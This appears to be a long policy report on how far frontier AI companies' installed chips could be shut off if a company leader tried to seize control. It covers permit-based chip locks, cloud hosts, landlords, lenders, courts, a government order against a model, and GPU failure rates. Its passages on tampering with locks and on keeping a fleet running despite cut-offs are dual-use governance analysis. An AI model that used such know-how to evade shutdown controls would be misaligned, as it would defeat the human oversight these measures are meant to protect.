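4. If everything is in order, the chip records the permit's number in protected memory, adds the allowance to a counter and works normally.
5. The counter goes down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit, and it does no more computation until it has one. A milder version could slow the chip down instead.

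Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations, because every AI chip can count them. The permit in his example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A GPU running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a fairly typical speed, would use these up in just under a week.

To stop a company, a regulator would refuse new permits and wait for the old ones to run out. With weekly permits, the whole fleet would stop within about a week. Refusing to supply new chips, by contrast, may take three to six months just to stop a fleet from growing. Shorter permits would work faster, but they would require more administration and increase the risk that a broken connection stopped lawful users.

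### Building the lock into firmware or into the chip

Petrie has worked out two versions, the earlier of which adds the permit check to the chip's firmware. The chip must accept only signed firmware, block older firmware and have some memory that outsiders cannot easily alter. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets all three requirements, although it is unclear how much of the protected memory is free. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the system could be in use within a year.

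The main advantage of the firmware version is that it could reach chips already in data centres. But their owners would have to install it, and a company whose plans it could obstruct would be reluctant to. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update, or make it a condition of favourable treatment when the owner wants to buy more chips. Chip makers might also require it to keep the warranty valid. Attestation could then prove that the owner had complied. Each of these measures depends on somebody acting while the company still obeys the law or wants more chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said that nobody can disable its GPUs, which implies that no such firmware was in use by then.

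The firmware version would offer limited protection against physical tampering, though Petrie thinks it would be expensive and difficult to tamper reliably with thousands of chips. A mistake in a single release could also undermine the whole system until every owner had updated.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of locks into the chip itself. Each lock, called a "security block", is a small circuit that controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or passing data along, and has its own counter to track its remaining allowance. When a block needs more allowance, it generates a random number and requests a permit that is valid only for that number, so old permits can't be reused. If a block's allowance runs out, its operation stops and the chip's results become faulty. Using the chip without permission would require disabling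 most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But designers would have to plan for them from the start, and a flaw in them could stop lawful users from running their chips. Customers with highly secure data centres might also object, because the blocks would have to send requests outside the building.

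| | Permit check in firmware | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | Protections that the H100 appears to have already | Thousands of new circuits, under 1% of the chip's area |
| Time to deploy | About a year at best | Years to design and produce; Petrie's earlier paper gives two to four for a lock in hardware |
| Chips covered | New chips, and old ones if their owners update | New chips only |
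| Protection | Limited against physical tampering | Much stronger against tampering with many chips |

Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion and good hardware engineers from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that tampers openly with its chips as a harder case, which the design should also try to withstand. The leader of a frontier AI company seems closer to such a state. The company's budget is many times $1 billion, as Anthropic's deal with xAI shows, and its own AI could help with the engineering. After an open seizure of control, there would also be no need for secrecy. These are reasons to doubt that the firmware version would resist tampering for long. It might not need to, though, because even a few weeks of idle chips could ruin a plan that depended on speed.

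### How long it would take to cover the world's chips

Suppose that from some date every new chip carries a licence to run and no older chip does. Suppose also that the world's total computing power triples each year and that the older chips all keep running. After *t* years the total is 3<sup>*t*</sup> times what it was at the start, while the older chips still amount to 1. The share of the world's computing power that carries the mechanism is therefore

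$$s(t) = 1 - 3^{-t}$$

The table shows what this would mean with a starting fleet of 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

| Years after the start | World total (million H100e) | With the mechanism | Without it | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 48 | 32 | 16 | two thirds |
| 2 | 144 | 128 | 16 | eight ninths |
| 3 | 432 | 416 | 16 | 96% |

The result depends on the growth rate. Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. At that rate the mechanism would cover 56% after one year and 81% after two.

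Coverage would rise quickly, but the number of older chips would not fall until their owners retired them. Someone who already had a large fleet of older chips could keep using it without permits.

If every chip OpenAI brought into use in 2025 had carried the mechanism, refusing permits at the end of the year would have left the company with only its older chips, about 400,000 H100e. An ordinary supply cut-off on the same day would have left it with all 1.7 million, and more on the way. Refusing permits would therefore reduce a company to the chips it had when the mechanism was introduced. Because a growing company would have more to lose each year, the mechanism would do much more to deter a leader from seizing control several years after its introduction than soon after it.

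The starting date therefore matters a great deal. If computing power tripled each year and security blocks took two years to reach the market, the stock of chips without them would be nine times as large as today's when the first protected chip arrived. With a four-year delay, it would be 81 times as large. The strongest reason to want the firmware version as well, despite its weaknesses, is that it could cover some of the chips companies buy in the meantime.

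### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The bill would require chip makers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It concerns chips that suppliers have already delivered, but it would not give anyone the ability to switch them off.

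Chip makers could track their chips in several ways. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and location signals from the chips themselves. Signals are the hardest to evade. They would also be the cheapest option, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, mentioned in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

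The industry publicly questions whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't comment on this claim. Fleet Intelligence already estimates location, which makes his account more believable.

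The bill has not become law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included it, while Newsroom America described it two days later as still under consideration. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering it and several related bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

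As drafted, the act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it, as Infobae points out. Its purpose is to stop chips sold legally abroad from ending up in China, so it would hardly affect an American frontier company. The locations of OpenAI's largest data centres are already roughly known, and confirming that the chips were still there would not stop OpenAI from using them.

Foster's next proposal is much closer to what the deterrence argument requires. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If the bill covered chips in the United States as well as exports, it could apply to American AI companies. His party will control the House of Representatives from January, which should help, but a bill that goes beyond the Chip Security Act will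 probably meet stronger industry opposition.

### Who would hold the switch?

Anyone who can stop the chips that AI companies depend on has power over those companies and could misuse it. Nvidia's comparison with the car dealer and the parking brake illustrates both this risk and the risk from hackers.

Parts of Nvidia's case don't apply to a licence to run. Nvidia objects to secret back doors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, but everybody would know about the permits, and owners would request them. The chips in Petrie's main designs contain only a public key, so nobody could learn from a chip how to produce a permit. A law could also exempt the GPUs in CT scanners and cars. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. If someone destroyed the signing keys, all the chips would eventually stop, and a thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited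 permits. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would reduce the damage.

Choosing who signs the permits is harder. Petrie advises against chip makers, because fear of bad publicity might lead them to grant permits they should refuse. Chip makers are also a poor choice when the danger comes from the head of an AI company. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators, and a head of Google who was trying to seize control would not refuse the company permits.

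A government regulator would avoid that problem, but a head of state may also try to seize control. A president who controlled the regulator could use the switch to take power by refusing permits to every AI company except a loyal one.

Petrie's answer is to require signatures from several independent bodies, which could be in different countries. Suppose there are nine bodies and each permit needs six signatures. A leader who had won over five of them could not keep the chips running, but any four could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. In general, with *n* bodies and *k* required signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop a chip. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a usurper to keep the chips running, but easier for a small group to shut down a lawful company.

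In the firmware version, each permit names a single chip, so the signers could refuse permits for one company's chips and let the others run. They would have to know which chips the company was using, and when a company rents its chips, the cloud host is the one most likely to know.

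## Who else can reach the installed chips?

Nvidia can't stop a chip it has delivered, but the chip's owner or the data center's operator can. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is nearly always another company, because their cloud partners hold "virtually all" of their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's main hosts in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and xAI in 2026.

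Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, although Meta has also begun renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly uses its two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, but it may not own every chip there. Press reports in October 2025 described a $20 billion financing in which a separate company would buy Nvidia GPUs for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI, with Nvidia investing up to $2 billion.

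A leader's control over installed chips also depends on their job. The chief executive of Google controls Google's data centres, while the head of Google DeepMind controls only the capacity that Google allocates to the lab. Google could reassign that capacity, much as a cloud host could.

### Cloud hosts

A company that rents chips uses them remotely. Its engineers log in through accounts that the host provides, and its programs connect over the host's network to machines in the host's building. The host can suspend the accounts, disconnect the machines or turn them off, and its staff need nobody's permission to enter because they already run the site. This might take minutes once someone gives the order. On a campus built for one customer, the customer may itself run much of the software on the machines, so suspending its accounts might not stop jobs already in progress, but the host would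 still control the network and the power.

Standard cloud contracts usually give the host the legal right to suspend a customer whose use breaks the law or endangers others. Frontier AI companies negotiate their own contracts in private, and those could require notice or arbitration before the host suspends them.

In January 2021, Amazon relied on its terms to cut off cloud service to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon concluded that Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and it ended the service with about a day's notice. Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned about a month later with another host.

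Amazon would find it much harder to drop Anthropic than Parler, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of its Trainium chips. Anthropic would also have more trouble replacing Amazon than Parler, which needed only ordinary servers. Still, at the end of 2025 Amazon alone could have cut off the roughly half of Anthropic's fleet that ran on Trainium.

The other half would have kept running, because a model is a set of files, and a company that loses one host can go on using its model wherever else it has capacity. Stopping a renter completely would require all its main hosts to cut it off, and a leader who expected trouble could spread the work among more hosts.

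Some of the computing power that runs a company's models is already outside its control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. They make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's fleet excludes Microsoft's chips, which could increase that estimate by up to a quarter. A leader who wanted every available chip for one project could not simply take the chips these cloud providers control.

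xAI hosts another frontier lab, Anthropic, at Colossus 1. It could end Anthropic's access to about 300,000 H100e, but it would lose a very large rent. If the head of SpaceX were the one seizing control, this power would increase the danger, because xAI could evict Anthropic and use the chips itself. Those 300,000 H100e are more than half of what xAI's two Memphis sites held at the end of 2025. Google has a similar but larger reserve, since about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud, and part of that serves outside customers.

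### Landlords and power companies

Some companies own their chips but rent the building that houses them. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under US investigation over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, did this in Malaysia. Its landlord there, Bridge Data Centres, belongs to the US investment firm Bain Capital.

Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord, Bridge Data Centres, ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough for about 60,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, which relays a Bloomberg report, identifies the new tenant as Zenlayer, a Los Angeles company, and attributes the news to a memo that Bridge sent its lenders in February. Tom's Hardware dates the termination to April.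 Bridge gave no reason, but Bloomberg's sources linked the decision to the US investigation. Megaspeed denies any part in smuggling or renting computing power to Chinese entities.

Bridge took back the space and the electricity. Observers had found Megaspeed's Nvidia servers at Bridge's sites the previous autumn, and ServerNews treats their fate as an open question. A landlord can stop chips from running in its building, but an owner who still has them may set them up elsewhere. A frontier company would need an empty data centre with hundreds of megawatts of power, and there are few of those.

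A second landlord followed in November, after the US put Megaspeed and several related firms on its Entity List, which bars them from buying advanced technology from American suppliers without a licence. According to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, the data-centre company DayOne immediately began telling its lenders that it would drop a Megaspeed unit that rented 18 megawatts, and promised to finish within 90 days. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reported that Malaysia's trade ministry had announced it would advise all data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed firms.

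The blacklist itself restricts only purchases, but it affected chips Megaspeed already had because landlords and a foreign government acted on it. Lenders also added pressure. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, US banks that had lent to its Malaysian site tightened the wording of their loan documents. DayOne needed to shed its links to Megaspeed before it could go public.

These landlords had weeks or months, and their tenant apparently did not resist. If a tenant refused to leave, the landlord would normally need a court order and officers to enforce it. A landlord that also ran the cooling and power could switch them off much sooner, though it might then have to defend itself in court.

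A power company can disconnect a data centre from the grid at a substation, without entering the site. Its legal grounds are usually unpaid bills, a grid emergency or an official order, and it normally has to give notice before disconnecting a paying customer. Backup generators would keep a data centre running for hours or days, or longer if fuel deliveries continued. A company with its own power plants depends less on the utility. SB Energy and its partner SoftBank, for example, plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation for a campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. They are also working with the local utility, AEP Ohio, on new grid connections, so the campus may still depend partly on the utility.

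### Lenders, lessors and Nvidia's guarantees

Many chips serve as security for a loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender can seize the chips and sell them. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for such loans, also lets the lender disable equipment in place. The lender can seize or disable the chips without going to court, but only if it does not breach the peace, so it cannot force its way past a company's guards. A firm that leases chips to a customer can likewise reclaim them if the customer breaks the lease.

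The borrower is often a cloud host, so the lender may have no contract with the AI company using the chips. The lender's rights also depend mainly on payment. A leader who seized control and kept paying the bills might never give the lender grounds to act, unless the loan forbade illegal use. Even then, the lender would want the chips to keep earning money and would probably look for a new operator before shutting anything down.

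Nvidia has also moved into financing, which might let it regain control over installed chips. In August 2026 it announced plans for financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. It expected the platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. The press release describes memorandums of understanding, under which the investors would judge each deal independently and still had to sign final agreements.

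Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said "We're not making loans," according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia might instead provide up to $125 billion of "residual-value support", a promise that the assets behind the loans will keep a minimum value. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* describes this as a likely reading of the deals. If a guarantor promised that chips would be worth at least $400 million at the end of a loan, and they then sold for $250 million, it would owe the lender the missing $150 million. Such a promise would make Nvidia responsible for a loss but would not make it the owner of the chips.

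Nvidia's income guarantees to neoclouds could give it access to installed chips, but only idle ones, because chips already rented to customers would not be available to it.

The largest deal is in Ohio, where SB Energy will build, own and operate a campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia supports the financing of the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, in return for a promise that the site will host only Nvidia systems. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* emphasises that Nvidia's guarantee protects the value of the buildings. According to Nvidia, the guarantee also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments.

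If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or otherwise fails to make required payments, Nvidia could take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). If the building then brought in less than its guaranteed value, Nvidia would generally pay the difference, up to $105 billion across the campus, and OpenAI would have to repay Nvidia.

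Taking over the lease would bring Nvidia closest to controlling installed chips, because it would become the tenant of the building where they stood. But it would not own the chips unless another contract gave it title. It also could not act quickly. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), which works through the filed contracts, finds that a main payment requires a qualifying default, then notices and time for the tenant to fix it, then a period in which Nvidia checks the claim and may choose its remedy. Each guarantee also starts only when its building is ready for service. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028.

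Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases, for about 15 years each. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that the leases should start between fiscal 2028 and 2029 and that Nvidia expects to hand them over to third parties. Until it does, Nvidia can choose who moves into those buildings, which adds to its influence over future capacity. But its financing today gives it no evident right to stop the chips OpenAI is using.

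### Courts

A court can order a company to stop using its chips or order a host to stop serving it. The request could come from a prosecutor, a lender or the company's own board, for example if the directors dismissed a chief executive who refused to leave. US judges can issue temporary orders within days, sometimes within hours, before hearing the whole case.

A court order against a cloud host would probably work, since the host has other customers and assets to protect. If the company runs its own data centre and its leader ignores the order, officers have to enter it to enforce the order. In the United States those officers belong to the executive branch, so a court has little force of its own against a leader whom the president supports.

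### The order that stopped Fable 5

The US government has already made a frontier company withdraw a running model on a few hours' notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for every customer that day.

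The government used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, sends these letters privately to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for something. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee that the letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications require, according to S&P Global (2026). That helps explain how quickly the government acted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the action the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

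The legal basis was shaky. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither clearly applies. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

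Negotiations ended the order within three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud hosts, may have prompted the export control on Anthropic. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, though Kessler insisted that the decision rested on the government's own assessment. If the report is right, a host that hesitates to cut off a customer can still take the matter to the government, which has more authority.

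The case is weaker evidence about chips than it first appears. Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly disagreed with, and it kept its other models running throughout. The order also let American employees keep using the two models inside the company. A leader with a small, loyal American staff could have fully complied and still kept the best model for private use. The chips that had been running that model for customers would have become available for this private use.

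Officials could stop the chips only by sending orders to the hosts or going to the sites. Export law is a weak basis for such orders when an American company uses American data centres for itself, because nothing crosses a border and no foreign party need be involved. Sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but it too depends on a foreign interest. An open attempt to seize power would give officials stronger grounds in criminal law, and police or soldiers could enter a data centre or cut its cables.

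A police raid can reach chips only if they are in the building. Hindustan Times reports that Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the request of the United States and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs. A frontier company could hardly move hundreds of thousands of chips unnoticed, so it would have to keep the police out to keep control of them.

### Why owning the data centre makes the difference

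The claim that a leader can keep using its installed chips is weakest for a company that rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on hosts that can shut off the chips remotely under a contract, without asking a court or a government. Splitting the fleet among several hosts reduces what any one of them can do, but each added host is another company that may notice what the leader is doing.

The claim is strongest for a company that owns its chips, buildings and power supply outright and has no lenders with rights over them. Courts and governments could still act against it, but they would probably have to use force if its leader refused to obey. Google and Meta come closest to this among the frontier developers. Google's leader could also take over the capacity its customers use. Anthropic's position could change if it bought its own data centres. The Ohio lease will not make OpenAI an owner,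 because SB Energy will keep the buildings.

The speeds below are rough. They count from the moment a party decides to act and leave aside whether it would decide in time.

| Party | Means | Speed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Suspends accounts, disconnects machines or turns them off, all from its own site | Minutes to hours, plus any notice; Parler had about a day | Contract terms, fear of losing the customer, or other hosts that keep serving it |
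| Landlord | Ends the lease; may also control power and cooling | Weeks to months; up to 90 days for DayOne | A tenant that refuses to leave or moves its chips |
| Power company | Disconnects the site from outside | Minutes, after any required notice | Backup generators or the company's own power plants |
| Lender or lessor | Takes back or disables the chips after a default | Weeks to months | A borrower that keeps paying, or guards at the site |
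| Nvidia as guarantor in Ohio | Takes over the lease, or has the building relet or sold | Not before 2028, and then only after notices and checks | OpenAI keeps paying |
| Court | Orders the company or its host to stop | Hours to days for a temporary order | A leader who ignores the order and runs the site |
| Government | Sends orders to the company or its hosts; can enter the site or cut its power | Hours for a letter; longer to take a defended site | Defiance, a lawsuit, or officials who side with the leader |

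## How long do installed chips keep working without the supplier?

If suppliers cut off a frontier company, most of its installed chips would probably keep working for years. Some would break each year and nobody would replace them. The company would also stop receiving Nvidia's fixes for bugs and security holes. In an ordinary market, an old chip's work eventually becomes worth less than the electricity it uses, but a cut-off would delay this because the company would have no newer chip to replace it with.

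### How often a GPU breaks

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, its largest model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run used up to 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its breakdown, reproduced by Glenn Lockwood, who writes about large computing systems, lists 148 faulty GPUs and 72 GPU memory faults.

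Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* estimates an annual failure rate of about 9% from Meta's 220 faults in 54 days. The faults equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs, and a year is nearly seven times as long as 54 days. But this treats each fault as the permanent failure of a different chip. Meta was counting interruptions, some of which probably came from the same machine or went away after a reset.

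*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent Meta data from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which, with eight GPUs in each server, is about ten a year for every 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of them, or about three a year per 100 GPUs.

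That is a third of the 2024 rate, but Salpekar and colleagues also estimate in the same paper that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as many failures per GPU. If GPU faults caused the same share of those failures, the rate would again be about 9%. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless larger jobs have more failures per GPU.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s, probably in part because each H100 has more than twice as much memory. Both chips can repair some of this damage by replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare one. On the H100s, this repair failed eight times. If each failure had ruined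 a different chip, about 3.3% of the H100s would have been lost per year.

The A100s had no such failures. There were ten cases of a server losing contact with one of its A100s, which is less than one a year per 100 GPUs, and a reset can fix some of them. However, Delta's GPUs were busy only 41% to 51% of the time on average. A frontier company may use its chips more heavily and lose more of them.

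Some reported rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. The citation doesn't specify whether IBM counted GPUs or whole servers, which can fail because of parts other than the GPU. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware fails each year, because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing.

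The 30% figure looks wrong even for Titan. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs. Titan ran for nearly seven years, and at 30% a year more than 90% of its GPUs would have failed. The actual share was 22%, or very roughly 4% a year. The 2.8 years may be the average age of only the GPUs that failed, which is a poor guide to how long the majority would last.

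The claim that data-centre GPUs survive only one to three years comes from an unnamed Google architect quoted in Tom's Hardware. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, a blog post, reports that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies sell computing time and have a reason to make their hardware sound durable. But the A100 came out in 2020, and Amazon could hardly make that claim if the chips usually wore out within three years.

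### Failures that need no new part

When a GPU "fails", the chip may be fine and engineers may only need to restart the program that was using it. Other faults require resetting the GPU or rebooting the whole server. An owner without a supplier has a lasting problem only if the fault returns after these steps.

Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary a lot. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. The remaining failures aren't all dead chips, because the paper groups faults that need only a reset with faults that need a new part.

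Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) separates these cases more clearly. Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, examined 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs in South Korea and recorded 17 failures in 55 days. If every failure had been permanent, that rate would mean losing 22% of the GPUs in a year. But ten of the 17 produced error codes for which Nvidia recommends restarting the program (two cases), resetting the GPU (six) or rebooting the server (two). None of these remedies involved a new part, although a fault that kept returning would eventually require one. The other seven failures were mostly unreachable machines and unexplained slowdowns.

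ByteDance's records are similar. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 19,968 CUDA errors over three months, but only 188 GPU memory errors and 76 cases of an unavailable GPU. These counts somewhat overstate the difference between software and hardware faults, since a broken chip can also cause a CUDA error.

A repair that needs no parts can still take a long time. On Delta, one memory error put a server out of use for 19 hours while operators cleared it of other work and reset it. A cut-off would not lengthen this delay, because the operators already do these repairs themselves.

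### What is left of 500,000 chips

Suppose a company has *N* chips when its suppliers cut it off, and each year it loses a share *a* of the remaining chips to faults that it cannot repair. After *t* years it has

$$N(1-a)^t$$

The table starts with 500,000 chips and uses the two rates that Meta's data suggest.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips left if 3% fail each year | Chips left if 9% fail each year |
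|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 492,000 | 477,000 |
| 1 | 485,000 | 455,000 |
| 3 | 456,000 | 377,000 |
| 5 | 429,000 | 312,000 |
| 10 | 369,000 | 195,000 |

If 3% of the chips failed each year, 86% would still work after five years and half after about 23 years. At 9% a year, 62% would still work after five years and half after a little over seven.

The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. The 9% figure assumes that no interruption could be fixed easily, while Meta's newer log and Delta's H100s both show rates of about 3%, even if every GPU fault destroyed a chip. Nvidia's warranty costs also suggest that few chips die, although they have risen quickly. According to Warranty Week (2026), claims grew from 0.17% of Nvidia's product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. These percentages measure money rather than chips, and they understate the failure rate when sales are growing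 fast, because the claims are for products sold earlier, when sales were lower.

The formula is least reliable for later years because it assumes a constant failure rate. Electronics often fail most when they are new and again when they are old. Tom's Hardware expects GPUs to fail more often later in their lives, and nobody has tracked a large fleet of H100s for ten years. For a leader who needs the chips for only six months, this uncertainty hardly matters, since even the higher rate would disable less than 5% of the company's fleet.

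### Spare servers and salvaged parts

Operators already keep some machines in reserve. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers beside the 60 in use and hardware trouble almost every week. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job would need about 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. A company with 500,000 chips that followed these examples would hold about 25,000 in reserve, enough to cover more than a year of losses at 3% a year. Those spares are already counted in the 500,000, so using them does not slow the decline in the total.

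When the spares ran out, the company could repair some broken servers with working parts from others. GPUs usually come eight to a server, and a large training job generally needs all eight. Suppose 9% of the GPUs die in a year and the faults fall at random. The chance that a server still has eight working GPUs is then 0.91<sup>8</sup>, or 47%. If technicians left every damaged server idle, the company could use only 235,000 of its 455,000 working GPUs. By moving GPUs between servers, it could use nearly all of them. If only 3% died in a year, moving GPUs would raise the number in use from 392,000 to almost 485,000.

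Moving GPUs takes skilled technicians, and some newer designs put GPUs and a main processor on one board, so a technician may have to replace the whole board. But if one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails, the company can leave it unrepaired and use the other seven for smaller jobs, such as running copies of a model that fits on a few chips.

Companies other than Nvidia make many of a server's parts. In Meta's newer log, drives, network equipment and similar components caused many of the interruptions. If only Nvidia had cut Meta off, Meta could still buy most of these, as well as power supplies and cooling equipment. The GPU and its built-in memory would be the hardest to replace.

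A renter would depend on the cloud host, which owns the spares, employs the technicians and decides which customer gets the machines that still work.

### Running on old software

After a cut-off, the company could freeze its software at the last versions of the driver, firmware and programming tools that worked together. Software doesn't wear out, so these would keep running the same models on the same chips, whether or not the licence still allowed it. But the company would miss later improvements and fixes.

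Recently delivered chips would lose the most if the supplier withdrew support. Cui and colleagues found that the H100s on Delta had far fewer faults in several important components than the A100s, and they credit part of the gain to better drivers. New chips also cause problems with third-party software. When engineers in South Korea began training a model called Solar Open on B200s, a programming tool they needed did not yet support the latest version of CUDA. Nvidia and the developers of such tools normally fix these problems over the first year or so. A company cut off a month after delivery would have to fix the problems on its own systems without help.

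Frontier companies have the engineers for much of this work. Salpekar and colleagues developed a way to keep a training job going when some machines fail by restarting only the affected group. With 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stoppage after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The method comes from Meta, so a customer without Nvidia's support could have developed it too. Nvidia has also published the source code for part of its Linux driver, which would help outsiders fix bugs there.

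Security would get worse over time. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, which makes any system without the fix an easier target. In July 2025, for example, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that lets isolated programs use a GPU. A malicious program could use the flaw to escape its isolation and take control of the server. The toolkit is open source, so a company could copy the fix without Nvidia's help, but it could not do the same for a firmware flaw because only Nvidia can sign new firmware.

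The danger from missing security fixes depends on who can run programs on the machines. A cloud host rents to thousands of strangers, any of whom might attack it. A company that ran only its own models on a closed network would be much safer, but after an attempted seizure of control it would face far more capable enemies, including intelligence agencies. The missing fixes would be a manageable risk for a few months, but over several years they could become a more serious weakness than chip failures.

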